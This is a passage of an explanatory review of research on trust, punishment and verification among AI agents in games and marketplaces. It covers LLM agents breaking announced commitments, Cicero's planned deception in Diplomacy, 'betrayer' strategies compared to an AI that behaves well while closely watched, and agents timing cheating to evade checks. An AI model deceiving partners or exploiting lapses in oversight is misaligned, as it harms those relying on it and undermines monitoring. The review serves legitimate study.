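The experiment tested only two models, both now old, but it shows that a rule that works on one model can backfire on another, even when the payoffs are identical. An operator that wants to rely on conditional trust would have to test it on the agents that trade in its marketplace.

### A manager with the power to punish

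In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put the enforcer inside the group. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so each token returns only 0.32 to the agent that contributed it. Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

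In most versions of the game, one agent is the manager and sees what each of the others contributed. Each round, it can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from the agent being punished or gives 3 to the agent being rewarded. Seyedin and colleagues tested six models, usually in groups of five copies of the same model. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and they ran each condition two to five times.

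In the next table, cooperation is the share of decisions in which an agent contributed at least one token. Neither condition had a manager.

| Model | Cooperation without talk | Average contribution without talk | Cooperation with public and private talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 | 100% |
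| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 | 62% |

The middle of this ranking is unreliable. Seyedin and colleagues repeated the condition without talk or a manager in another experiment, and that time DeepSeek cooperated 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 55.5 per cent. Grok and Qwen were at the bottom in both runs.

In the paper's comparisons, a manager who could punish agents added little to the cooperation they reached by talking alone. The headline result is that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 per cent once a manager could punish it, but the groups with a manager could also talk, and talk alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95 per cent. Qwen cooperated 62 per cent of the time with talk alone and between 56 and 76 per cent under a manager, depending on how the group chose one.

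Groups that mixed five of the six models give a cleaner test, because they could talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without one, the mix that left out Qwen still cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time, but the five that included it fell to between 80.5 and 90 per cent. So enforcement raised cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that contained an agent inclined to defect.

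Seyedin and colleagues argue that a group without a manager can contain one defector but not two. Four copies of Claude did keep one Qwen cooperating throughout. But the mix without Grok also had only one habitual defector, and its cooperation still fell to 85.5 per cent, so peer influence apparently depends on which models the peers are.

In another experiment, an agent running on one model managed four workers running on another. Groups with Qwen workers cooperated 91 to 95 per cent of the time when the manager was Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, and the results table shows no punishments or rewards in any pairing. If the managers increased cooperation, the threat of punishment must have been enough to do it.

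Qwen contributed more under a manager, but its promises were still unreliable. Across all the experiments, it made 143 explicit promises about its contributions and broke 13.3 per cent of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. In the groups with a manager, the researchers' software flagged between 13 and 33 per cent of Qwen's promises as broken, counting vaguer statements too.

The researchers also made punishments less visible. In the standard version, everyone saw who was punished and why. In the hidden version, only the target knew, and in the anonymous version, the target lost tokens without learning who had taken them. When punishment was anonymous, the rate of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0 per cent for Claude, 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.3 per cent for Grok. Qwen's rate stayed at about 21 per cent.

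The manager could see every contribution in all three versions, so the chance of detection did not change. Visible punishment may deter the agents that see it as well as the agent punished. But the increases are small, and Seyedin and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few percentage points, because they did not estimate how much results vary between runs.

Paying the manager also led more models to send private messages that the researchers classed as offers of a deal. Only Claude and Qwen sent them when the job was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did when it paid 5 tokens a round. The paper describes these offers as favours in return for votes, but some of its examples only propose matching contributions, and nobody had checked the classification against human judgement.

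Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups of identical AI models kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators enforce because users will leave them if they don't, but managers here rarely faced that consequence. Voters may have had little reason to replace them, since cooperation in the mixed groups was almost complete.

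### Why peers leave the punishing to others

Where there is no regulator or manager, the agents themselves have to punish those that break agreements. Suppose ten buyers use the same dishonest seller. Gathering the evidence to get it expelled would cost one buyer $30 in time and save all ten buyers $20 each. The group would gain $170 overall, but the buyer that did the work would lose $10, while the other nine would gain $20 each. Each buyer therefore prefers to wait for another to act, and the seller goes on cheating.

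This is the free-rider problem in punishment. If the buyers split the $30 cost of complaining, each would pay $3 and end up $17 better off. But a buyer that refused to pay would still get the full $20, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The problem disappears if one buyer is large enough to save more than $30 by itself, or if the victim receives compensation for complaining.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and negotiate before each move, but nobody has to keep a bargain. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) built agents that could agree on contracts about their next moves. The agents learned from records of human games and then by trial and error, and were not language models. Their contracts were formal lists of permitted moves.

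Kramár and colleagues found that when contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. But if contracts could be broken, agents that did so whenever it seemed profitable won two or three times as often as agents that always kept theirs. The researchers then tried two defences. One kind of agent stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract with it. The other, which they called a sanctioning agent, tried to make the offender lose.

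A sanctioning agent chooses the move that maximises its own chance of winning minus the offender's. Suppose one move gives it a 30 per cent chance and the offender 20 per cent, and another gives it 27 per cent and the offender 10. It picks the second, because the difference is 17 points rather than 10. If the game has a single winner, the 13 points the two lose between them go to the other five players, who did none of the punishing.

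The defence worked as long as enough agents took part. When sanctioning agents outnumbered contract-breakers, they won more often. Kramár and colleagues then tuned a contract-breaker to choose when to break its contracts with six sanctioning agents. It learned to keep 99.7 to 99.8 per cent of its contracts. It usually broke them late in the game, when it had much to gain and its opponents were too weak to retaliate. It won only 1 to 1.7 per cent more often than its opponents.

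This is another example of the patient opportunist. Sanctioning was also unstable, because agents that kept learning could gain by leaving punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues suggest that keeping such a population honest may require additional mechanisms, such as repeated games against the same opponents.

Work on Diplomacy soon moved to agents that negotiate in ordinary language. The best known is Meta's Cicero. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested it in two dozen games with people and found that it was consistently the stronger player. Research on punishment among language models has mostly used simpler games, and the models have not punished the way people do.

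In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a common-pool game in which they could join a group that allowed punishments and rewards. People in an earlier version of the experiment had punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and DeepSeek-V3 punished about once for every twenty rewards. Some models still cooperated well, such as Llama 3.3, which contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions.

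*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that, in a similar game, letting players punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. The same change lowered final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among language-model agents of every size tested.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested peer punishment in a marketplace. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, told to care only about their own gain, bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. They could accept a trade and then fail to deliver. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The researchers compared eight arrangements by the average honest agent's gain over the whole run.

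| Arrangement | Gain in rounds 1–50, before any cheats joined | Gain over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic outside regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Punishment by other traders | 189 | 685 |

Punishment by other traders, at a cost of 1 to the punisher and 3 to the target, came last of the eight arrangements. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, but that doesn't fit well. If every agent had left punishment to others, there would have been none, and the market should have done about as well as the one with talk only. But the market with punishment earned far less, even before the cheats arrived. Perhaps the agents wasted money punishing one another, or traded less for fear of being punished. Ng and Shen do not report how often agents punished, and they ran each arrangement only once.

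The adjudicator should have avoided the free-rider problem, because a victim paid 1 to complain and received 3 if it won. Yet the market with the adjudicator came second last. Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk of a fine for a false complaint discouraged agents from complaining.

The outside regulator was a program that warned traders who cheated too often, then fined them, and finally suspended them for three rounds. It did slightly better than talk alone, but each was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Because the program applied its rules automatically, the experiment did not test whether a regulator with a budget to protect would do the same.

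## How much should an agent check its partners?

A buyer that can't rely on an operator or other buyers to punish cheats has to check for cheating itself, which takes time or money. Perret and colleagues treat trust as checking a partner less once it has behaved well, and they used an evolutionary game model to work out when this benefits an agent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar measure to language models by counting the checks they pay for.

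### Five ways to deal with a partner

Two agents play the same game for many rounds. In each round, each agent can cooperate or defect, and neither knows what the other did unless it gives up some of its payoff to check. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, first studied this set-up in the prisoner's dilemma, using five strategies.

| Strategy | What it does | When it pays for a check |
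|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until its partner has cooperated often enough, then keeps cooperating | Every round at first, then with probability *k* |
| Betrayer | Cooperates until it reaches the same threshold, then always defects | Every round at first, then never |

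"Often enough" means that the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, *θ*. With a threshold of three, a trusting buyer reads the first three deliveries in full and then only a random selection. If it finds a bad one, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

The betrayer is the patient cheat described in earlier sections. Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch it closely and pursues other goals once they watch less closely.

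What a trusting cooperator and a betrayer earn against each other depends mainly on how long the betrayal goes unnoticed. Let mutual cooperation pay 1 and mutual defection 0, as in Perret and colleagues' model, and let *f* be the cost of a check. In the first *θ* rounds both cooperate and both check, so each earns *θ*(1 − *f*). The betrayer then defects in every round until the truster happens to check. If *n* rounds remain after the threshold, the average number of rounds in which the truster cooperates with a defector is

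*E* = (1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ) / *k*,

which is close to 1/*k* in a long relationship. In each of these rounds the truster gets the sucker's payoff, *S*, and the betrayer gets the temptation payoff, *T*. After the discovery both defect and earn nothing, but the truster is playing tit-for-tat again and pays for a check in every remaining round. Their totals are therefore

trusting cooperator: *θ*(1 − *f*) + *S* × *E* − *f*(*n* − *E*)

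betrayer: *θ*(1 − *f*) + *T* × *E*

Han and colleagues' default values are *T* = 2, *S* = −1, a threshold of 3, 50 rounds in total, and 0.25 for both *k* and *f*. With these values, the betrayal lasts four rounds on average, and the betrayer ends with 10.25 and the truster with −12.5. Checking a partner that never cooperates again accounts for 10.75 of the truster's loss, so a truster that could leave instead would end with −1.75.

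Two trusting cooperators earn about 46.3 each over the same 50 rounds, so a betrayer that meets a truster earns less than a quarter of what it could have earned by cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players earn only 37.5 each because every check reduces their earnings.

### When does checking less pay?

Whether a buyer should check less often depends on how many of the sellers that reach the threshold are betrayers. Suppose 100 rounds remain after the threshold, a check costs 0.05, a trusting buyer checks one round in ten, and each round of cooperating with a betrayer costs the buyer 1. Suppose also the buyer leaves as soon as it catches a betrayal.

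With a loyal seller, checking every round costs 5, while a trusting buyer that checks one round in ten spends 0.5 and so saves 4.5. With a betrayer, a buyer that always checks loses 1 before it leaves, while the trusting buyer loses about 10, or 9 more. Checking less is therefore better on average if fewer than one seller in three is a betrayer. If both buyers stayed and kept checking, as in the model, the extra loss would be about 8.5 and the one-in-three limit would hardly change.

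The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Saved with a loyal seller | Extra loss with a betrayer | Checking less pays if betrayers are fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.5 | 9 | 33% |
| Loss of 10 per round of betrayal | 4.5 | 90 | 5% |
| Loss of 0.2 per round of betrayal | 4.5 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Each check costs 0.2 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| Each check costs 0.01 | 0.9 | 9 | 9% |
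| Only 10 rounds remain | 0.45 | 5.5 | 8% |
| Buyer checks one round in 50 | 4.9 | 42 | 10% |

A buyer should relax less when betrayal would hurt more, and also when checks are cheap, because relaxing then saves little. In a long relationship, it should relax only if the odds of meeting a betrayer are below *nkf*/*L*, where *nkf* is the cost of occasional checks on a loyal seller (0.5 in the example) and *L* is the loss per round of betrayal.

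All of this assumes that the agent deals with the seller, and compares two ways of doing so. When 71 per cent of sellers are betrayers, the agent may do better not to deal at all, which is the earlier question about the value of trust.

### How often should the buyer look?

A buyer can also choose *k*. More frequent checks cost more when the seller is loyal but end a betrayal sooner. Suppose 10 per cent of sellers in the original example are betrayers. Counting both checks and losses, the buyer's average cost is 10 if it never checks, 4.6 if it checks every round, and about 1.35, the minimum, if it checks 15 per cent of rounds.

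That best rate is roughly

*k* = √(odds of a betrayer × *L* / (*n* × *f*)).

Because of the square root, a fourfold rise in the loss only doubles the best rate. The buyer should check 47 per cent of rounds at a loss of 10 per round, and every round at a loss of 45 or more. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, trusting cooperators did best at an intermediate rate of checking unless checks were free, because frequent checks reduced their earnings and rare ones left them open to betrayers.

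Promise theory, the basis of Burgess's account of promises, also contains a square root. Burgess divides trust into two parts. The first is trustworthiness, a running summary of how well a partner has kept its promises, which an agent uses to decide whether to deal with that partner at all. The second is how often the agent checks the partner once they have begun dealing. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) likewise describes trust as a continuous process of watching other agents.

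In Burgess's formula, the agent takes the gap between its own effort and what it expects of its partner, then subtracts the risk it is willing to accept. Its checking rate is proportional to the square root of the remainder. If the gap is 10 and the accepted risk is 1, the remainder is 9. If the gap grows to 37 and the accepted risk stays the same, the remainder is 36 and the agent checks twice as often. The agent doesn't check if the accepted risk equals or exceeds the gap.

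Burgess derives this formula from an analogy with kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. He doesn't specify the units, so a buyer can't use the formula to work out how many files to read. The square root in the translation deal calculation comes from prices and probabilities instead, so its match with Burgess's formula may be a coincidence.

Burgess also explains why no agent can watch everything. Under the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, a receiver can reconstruct a varying signal perfectly only if it samples at least twice as fast as the signal's quickest variation. If all agents in a network are equally fast, none can sample the others twice as fast as they act, so they will miss some signals.

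A buyer rarely needs a perfect record of a seller's deliveries. Occasional checks are enough to catch a seller that has started to send junk every time. But the buyer should pick which deliveries to check at random, because a seller that knows the buyer reads every tenth file can cheat on the other nine.

The betrayer in the model betrays its partner as soon as it reaches the threshold, though it would earn more by waiting. Suppose a seller earns 1 from an honest round and 2 from cheating, and the buyer checks one round in ten. Over the last 100 rounds, the seller earns about 20 if it cheats from the start and 100 if it stays honest. If it knows which round is the last, it does best to stay honest until seven rounds remain and then cheat. A buyer that suspects this should check more often as the end approaches.

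People seem to do the opposite. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke had 152 people play a trust game with a fixed number of rounds. They varied whether first players could see what their partners had done and how much it cost to find out. According to Perret and colleagues, players checked less when checking cost money and in later rounds. Checking less in later rounds looks like the trusting strategy, but it leaves players less protected at the end of the game.

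Checking may also damage goodwill. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, gave 37 people €6 in each round, which they could keep or invest with a partner. Before deciding, they could uncover up to 25 of the partner's past decisions. They uncovered fewer when each one cost 5 cents and when the record was clear. When looking was free, they also uncovered fewer if they believed the partner would find out how many they had uncovered.

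The most common view among the participants was that partners would be less likely to return money if they knew they were being checked. The experiment didn't test this, because the partners were computer-generated. Of the rules Ma and colleagues fitted to the data, the one that fit best was to keep checking until the remaining uncertainty was tolerable. Participants tolerated more uncertainty when checking cost money or when the partner would find out.

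### Where trusting strategies spread

The break-even calculation treats the share of betrayers as fixed. In the evolutionary model, that share changes as players copy higher earners or occasionally try a different strategy. For each strategy, Perret and colleagues measured how much of the time all 100 players in the population used it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat produces most of the cooperation when checking has no cost, but it becomes rare as the cost rises, and the trusting cooperator takes its place. With Han and colleagues' payoffs, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, the trusting cooperator was the most common strategy for checking costs up to about 0.3. At high checking costs, always defecting was the most common. Adding the two trust-based strategies to the other three raised the level of cooperation at every checking cost they tried, although one of the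 two is designed to exploit trust.

Perret and colleagues then varied the temptation and the sucker's payoff to cover the Stag Hunt, where an agreement to cooperate is self-enforcing, and Snowdrift. In the latter, each agent would rather leave the work to its partner but would do it alone if the partner refused, like two drivers with shovels stuck behind a snowdrift.

Trusting cooperators were common in all three games, but they increased cooperation substantially only where the temptation to defect was high. They increased it hardly at all in the Stag Hunt, where tit-for-tat players help cooperation get started and agents that always cooperate can then take over without ever checking their partners. Trust can therefore be widespread in a population without being the reason its members cooperate.

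Trust can also reduce cooperation. In Han and colleagues' version, this happened when checks lowered payoffs only slightly but trusting cooperators rarely made them. Betrayers exploited these careless trusters and became more common. Without either trust-based strategy, players would have used tit-for-tat, which was careful enough to avoid the problem.

How well trusting cooperators do depends on the stakes and the length of the relationship. Han and colleagues multiplied all the game's payoffs by the same factor while leaving the cost of a check unchanged. At a tenth of the normal stakes, checks cost too much relative to the benefits of cooperation, and most players always defected. At medium stakes, trusting cooperators did best. At a thousand times the normal stakes, in relationships of about 20 rounds, betrayers dominated and trusting cooperators almost disappeared. In longer relationships,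 trusting cooperators remained the most common strategy even at high stakes.

Han and colleagues attribute the success of betrayal to its huge immediate gain, which a few rounds of cooperation can't make up for. That can't be the whole explanation, because higher stakes multiply the value of later cooperation by the same factor. Higher stakes also make players in this model copy the best earners more strictly, so a strategy that loses while it is rare has almost no chance of spreading by luck. With the default payoffs and negligible checking costs, if relationships last 20 rounds, trusting cooperators earn more than betrayers only once they make up about 32 in 100 players. If relationships last 100 rounds, 6 in 100 are enough.

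Two assumptions affect these results, one about what each agent knows and one about which agents meet. The first is that the betrayer has the same threshold as the truster, so it betrays exactly when the truster stops checking every round. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust. A betrayer that acted one round too early would profit only once before the truster noticed, instead of for about ten rounds at *k* = 0.1. A buyer should therefore keep its threshold secret.

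The other assumption is that any two players are equally likely to meet. Players can't seek out partners that have treated them well or hear about betrayals from others. In a real marketplace, buyers return to good sellers and warn each other about bad ones, which would probably help trusting buyers. Perret and colleagues note that cooperation can evolve more easily when players mostly meet their neighbours.

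### Mistakes and second chances

Trusting cooperators cope with accidents better than tit-for-tat does, because they don't see most of them. Suppose an honest seller fails by mistake in 2 per cent of rounds. Over 100 rounds, a buyer that checks every round has an 87 per cent chance of finding a failure and retaliating. If the buyer checks only one round in ten, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

Perret and colleagues let every player make such errors. Always defecting became more common as errors increased, but trusting cooperators remained fairly common even when 5 per cent of moves were mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based strategies added the most cooperation when the error rate was 2 to 3 per cent. In the Stag Hunt, they added almost nothing without errors but helped once errors were possible.

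How often an agent should check its partners also depends on the game. When Perret and colleagues lowered *k* from 0.25 to 0.04, cooperation rose in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is more tempting.

The drawback of this tolerance is that a seller that cheats on purpose in 2 per cent of rounds is just as likely to escape notice as one that makes honest mistakes. That may not matter if each failure does the buyer little harm, but if one bad delivery could ruin the buyer, a low rate of checking is dangerous even with a seller that has never been caught.

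In the model, a trusting cooperator that discovers a defection never trusts that partner again, even if the defection was an accident. In the example, an honest seller that makes mistakes has an 18 per cent chance of permanently losing the buyer's trust within 100 rounds. Perret and colleagues expect that letting players rebuild trust could increase cooperation but also help betrayers that behave well for a while and then cheat again.

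The length of the second trial period would decide which effect is larger. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from each honest round, loses 1 from each round of betrayal and checks one round in ten after the trial. With a threshold of three honest rounds, a seller could cheat in about ten rounds out of every thirteen, and the buyer would lose about 7 per cycle. To come out ahead, the buyer would need a trial of more than ten honest rounds, and slightly longer to cover the cost of checking.

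### Users who can trust or check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to people who use an AI product repeatedly. The developer's product is either safe or unsafe throughout. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and some play tit-for-tat, which here means checking every round and giving up the product if it is unsafe. A fourth group starts the same way but, after three safe rounds, checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth checks at that rate after three unsafe rounds, to see whether the product has improved.

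The next table gives average payoffs per round for a ten-round relationship. A safe product is worth 4 to the user, and an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. The developer earns 4 from an adopter, pays 0.5 to make the product safe, and is fined only 0.1 for selling an unsafe one. A check costs the user 0.5.

| User | User gets from a safe product | User gets from an unsafe product | Safe developer gets | Unsafe developer gets |
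|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after good rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after bad rounds | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer does slightly better than a safe one with users who never check, but it loses nearly everything with users who do. So if everyone at least tries the product, safety is more profitable as long as more than about 11 per cent of users check. But once developers are safe, users who never check do best, so checking becomes rarer and developers have less reason to stay safe.

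In the paper's simulations of very large populations, the outcome depended on the cost of a check. When the cost was low, developers became safe and stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety and adoption rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users first adopted products without checking them, developers then switched to unsafe products, and users finally stopped adopting them.

A fine larger than the cost of safety, 0.5, makes safe development stable even if nobody checks. But an outcome with unsafe products and no adopters is also stable, whatever the fine, because a developer without customers would pay for safety and get nothing back. Users who check and adjust can help a population avoid that outcome, though it remains possible.

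Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers that learned from their own results instead of copying others. When a check cost 1, most developers still made safe products, but when it cost 2, nearly all made unsafe ones and users stopped adopting products. When the learners tried random strategies 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, 56 per cent of developers remained safe even when a check cost 2. The random choices kept a few users checking, which was enough to make unsafe products less profitable.

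These results support the paper's advice to make checking easier, for instance through independent audits and standard documentation. They are weaker evidence that users can safely check less, because a developer in the model can't sell a safe product for three rounds and then switch to an unsafe one. A user who checks less after good rounds therefore never does worse than one who always checks.

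If a developer could switch to an unsafe product after the third round, users who had relaxed their checks would keep using it for about 3.5 of the remaining seven rounds. The developer would earn about 13.5 in those seven rounds, compared with 24.5 if it stayed safe. Switching would earn it more only in the last round, or if the unsafe product were much cheaper to make.

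## Do language-model agents keep their agreements?

How much an agent should check its partners depends on how often they break their agreements, and in experiments with language models that rate has varied. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement it made in one simple game and broke 62 per cent of them in another. Some broken announcements harmed the other players a lot, some did them no harm, and some left everyone better off.

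### Cicero's promises in Diplomacy

An early dispute over whether language models keep their agreements concerned Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent. Meta said in 2022 that it had trained Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. A planning program chose the moves and a language model wrote messages to fit them, so a promise normally matched Cicero's plan when it made the promise. But the program kept recalculating the plan as the talks went on, and nothing required Cicero to follow the earlier plan.

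In a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems, Peter Park and colleagues argued that some of Cicero's deceptions were more than changes of plan. In one game Cicero, playing France, seems to have planned its deception from the start. It agreed with Germany to trick England, promised England help in defending the North Sea and, once England believed this, told Germany that they could attack. Deception may not have mattered much to Cicero's success, though, because *More Victories, Less Cooperation* concluded that Cicero had difficulty deceiving and persuading people and won mainly through strategy.

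Many of today's agents choose their moves and write their messages with the same model, so Cicero's record is a poor guide to theirs.

### A test with assigned announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a much simpler test in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. Each model read the rules of a game, a line stating what it had publicly announced, and a summary of the other players' announcements. It then chose its real move in private.

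In one of the six games, fishermen share a lake and each catches up to five fish, but nobody gets anything if the total exceeds three per fisherman. In another, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. The model was the only real player in an imagined group of three to five. Shi and colleagues gave every model each of 756 situations five times and used its most common answer for each.

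On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of situations. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 68.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the average, and GPT-5 was at 63.9 per cent. Group size made almost no difference.

These figures need careful interpretation because the models had not promised anything. The experimenters assigned every possible announcement in turn, including many bad moves that no sensible player would have announced. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty, and partners had no later round in which to retaliate. The prompt also gave the model the goal of maximising its payout.

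An opportunist in that position would always take the most profitable move, assuming the others did as they had announced, and so would depart from its own announcement in about 63 per cent of the situations. GPT-5 departs at almost exactly that rate, and most of the other models come close. The average of 56.6 per cent therefore shows mainly that these models follow the payoffs when they have no other reason to keep their word.

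Shi and colleagues argue that a model which breaks a promise it was assigned would probably also break one it made itself. That isn't obvious, since people may feel less bound by promises that someone else wrote for them.

### Who gains when an agent departs from its announcement?

Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by their effect on the agent and on the group, again assuming that everyone else did what they had announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of departure, as a share of the situations that allowed it.

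| Kind of departure | Agent | Group | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Suppose three fishermen share the lake, so the limit is nine fish. The model has announced that it will catch two, and the other two have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and all three benefit, so this is a win-win departure. Catching none would be altruistic.

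The label "win-win" is sometimes too generous. If all three models have announced that they will catch nothing and one catches five fish, its departure also counts as win-win, because the lake survives. The other two gain nothing, and they may feel cheated because they held back when they could have fished.

The pool of tokens is a better test of honesty, because putting in less than announced always benefits the agent and always hurts the group. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B put in less than they had announced every time they announced a contribution above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 50 to 60 per cent of the time. Qwen3-30B never did, but it also kept nearly all its announcements in a game where breaking them usually helped the agent and hurt nobody, so it may just have repeated the number in the prompt.

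When agents break an agreement in a way that amounts to sabotage, it often looks like a mistake. For example, some models caught more fish than they had announced, pushed the total over the limit and ended up with nothing themselves.

### Did the models know they were breaking a promise?

Breaking an agreement counts as defection only if the model does so knowingly. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 answers that departed from the announcement and grade how far the reasoning acknowledged the departure.

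Half the answers did not mention the announcement. Another 4 per cent mentioned it but not the departure from it, and 30 per cent acknowledged a change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". About 5 per cent used words like "lie" or "defect" or were similarly explicit. The remaining 12 per cent reasoned strategically, for instance by pointing out that the final move was private or that others might depart too.

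The paper concludes that most of the models broke promises without saying so, but its scores support a weaker claim. For five of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the answers that broke a promise acknowledged the change, at least in neutral terms. The two smallest OpenAI models lower the overall rate of acknowledgement, because between 85 and 90 per cent of their promise-breaking answers acknowledged nothing.

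A model's silence is also weak evidence of ignorance here, because the prompt included the announcement and asked only for brief reasoning. Some companies also filter the reasoning their models show. Some answers are hard to interpret. In one, Qwen3-30B wrote that it should keep its promise to catch no fish, because catching any would violate it, and then caught five.

### Announcements the agents made themselves

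In a second experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents made their own announcements and played the same six games for ten rounds. At first, all five agents in a group ran on the same model.

At the start of each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it planned to tell the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Once all five had spoken, each chose its actual move. They then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again before the next round. Breaking an announcement still carried no fixed penalty, but the others could now react to it.

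The table shows how often the agents did something other than what they had announced.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar: go out or stay at home, when the bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Shared lake: catch fish without exceeding the limit | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
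| Volunteer's dilemma: one player must give up a small gain or all lose heavily | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods: put tokens into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link: choose an effort level, when the lowest one sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

Across the games, Llama broke an average of 64 per cent of its announcements, GPT-5.2 48 per cent and Claude 33 per cent. The ranking varied by game. Llama was by far the most reliable of the three in the lake game, and GPT-5.2 was the most reliable in the volunteer's dilemma. A buyer that knew only a model's average could badly misjudge what the model would do in a particular deal.

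These rates are far higher than those Seyedin and colleagues found in their experiment with managers and punishments, where most models broke roughly 1% or fewer of their explicit promises. The planning step may be part of the reason, because asking an agent what it will do and then, separately, what it will say suggests that the two could differ. The prompt again told agents to maximise their own outcome. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for agents in real use.

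### Planned breaches and changes of mind

The private plans show whether an agent already intended to do something different when it made its announcement. It did in about 79 per cent of the breaches across all the games, and in nearly all of those in the diner's dilemma. A typical plan in that game was to announce the cheap dish to win the others' trust, then order the expensive one.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteer's dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches. In the rest, it announced what it intended to do, then did something else after seeing what the others had announced. An agent that does this hasn't lied, but it still lets down anyone who relied on its announcement.

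Agents also sometimes planned to deceive but then did what they had announced, so a count of broken announcements misses these cases. GPT-5.2 did this in 18 per cent of its decisions in the volunteer's dilemma, and Claude did it in 22 per cent of its decisions in the El Farol bar game.

A written plan is itself model output and may not describe what produced the move. Still, an agent that writes a plan to announce one dish and order another has stated the deception explicitly. In the first experiment, half of the answers that departed from the announcement didn't mention it. How aware a model seems therefore depends partly on whether researchers ask for a plan beforehand or a short reason afterwards.

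### Four patterns over ten rounds

In some games, the agents went against their announcements at a consistently high rate. GPT-5.2's rate never fell below 90 per cent in the diner's dilemma, and Llama's never fell below 95 per cent in the El Farol bar game.

In other games, the models quickly became more honest. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and fewer than 30 per cent in every later round. In the public-goods game, Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the last.

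Improvement was slower in the weakest-link game, where Llama's rate fell from 72 to 10 per cent. Claude's rate at the lake fell from 95 to 41 per cent.

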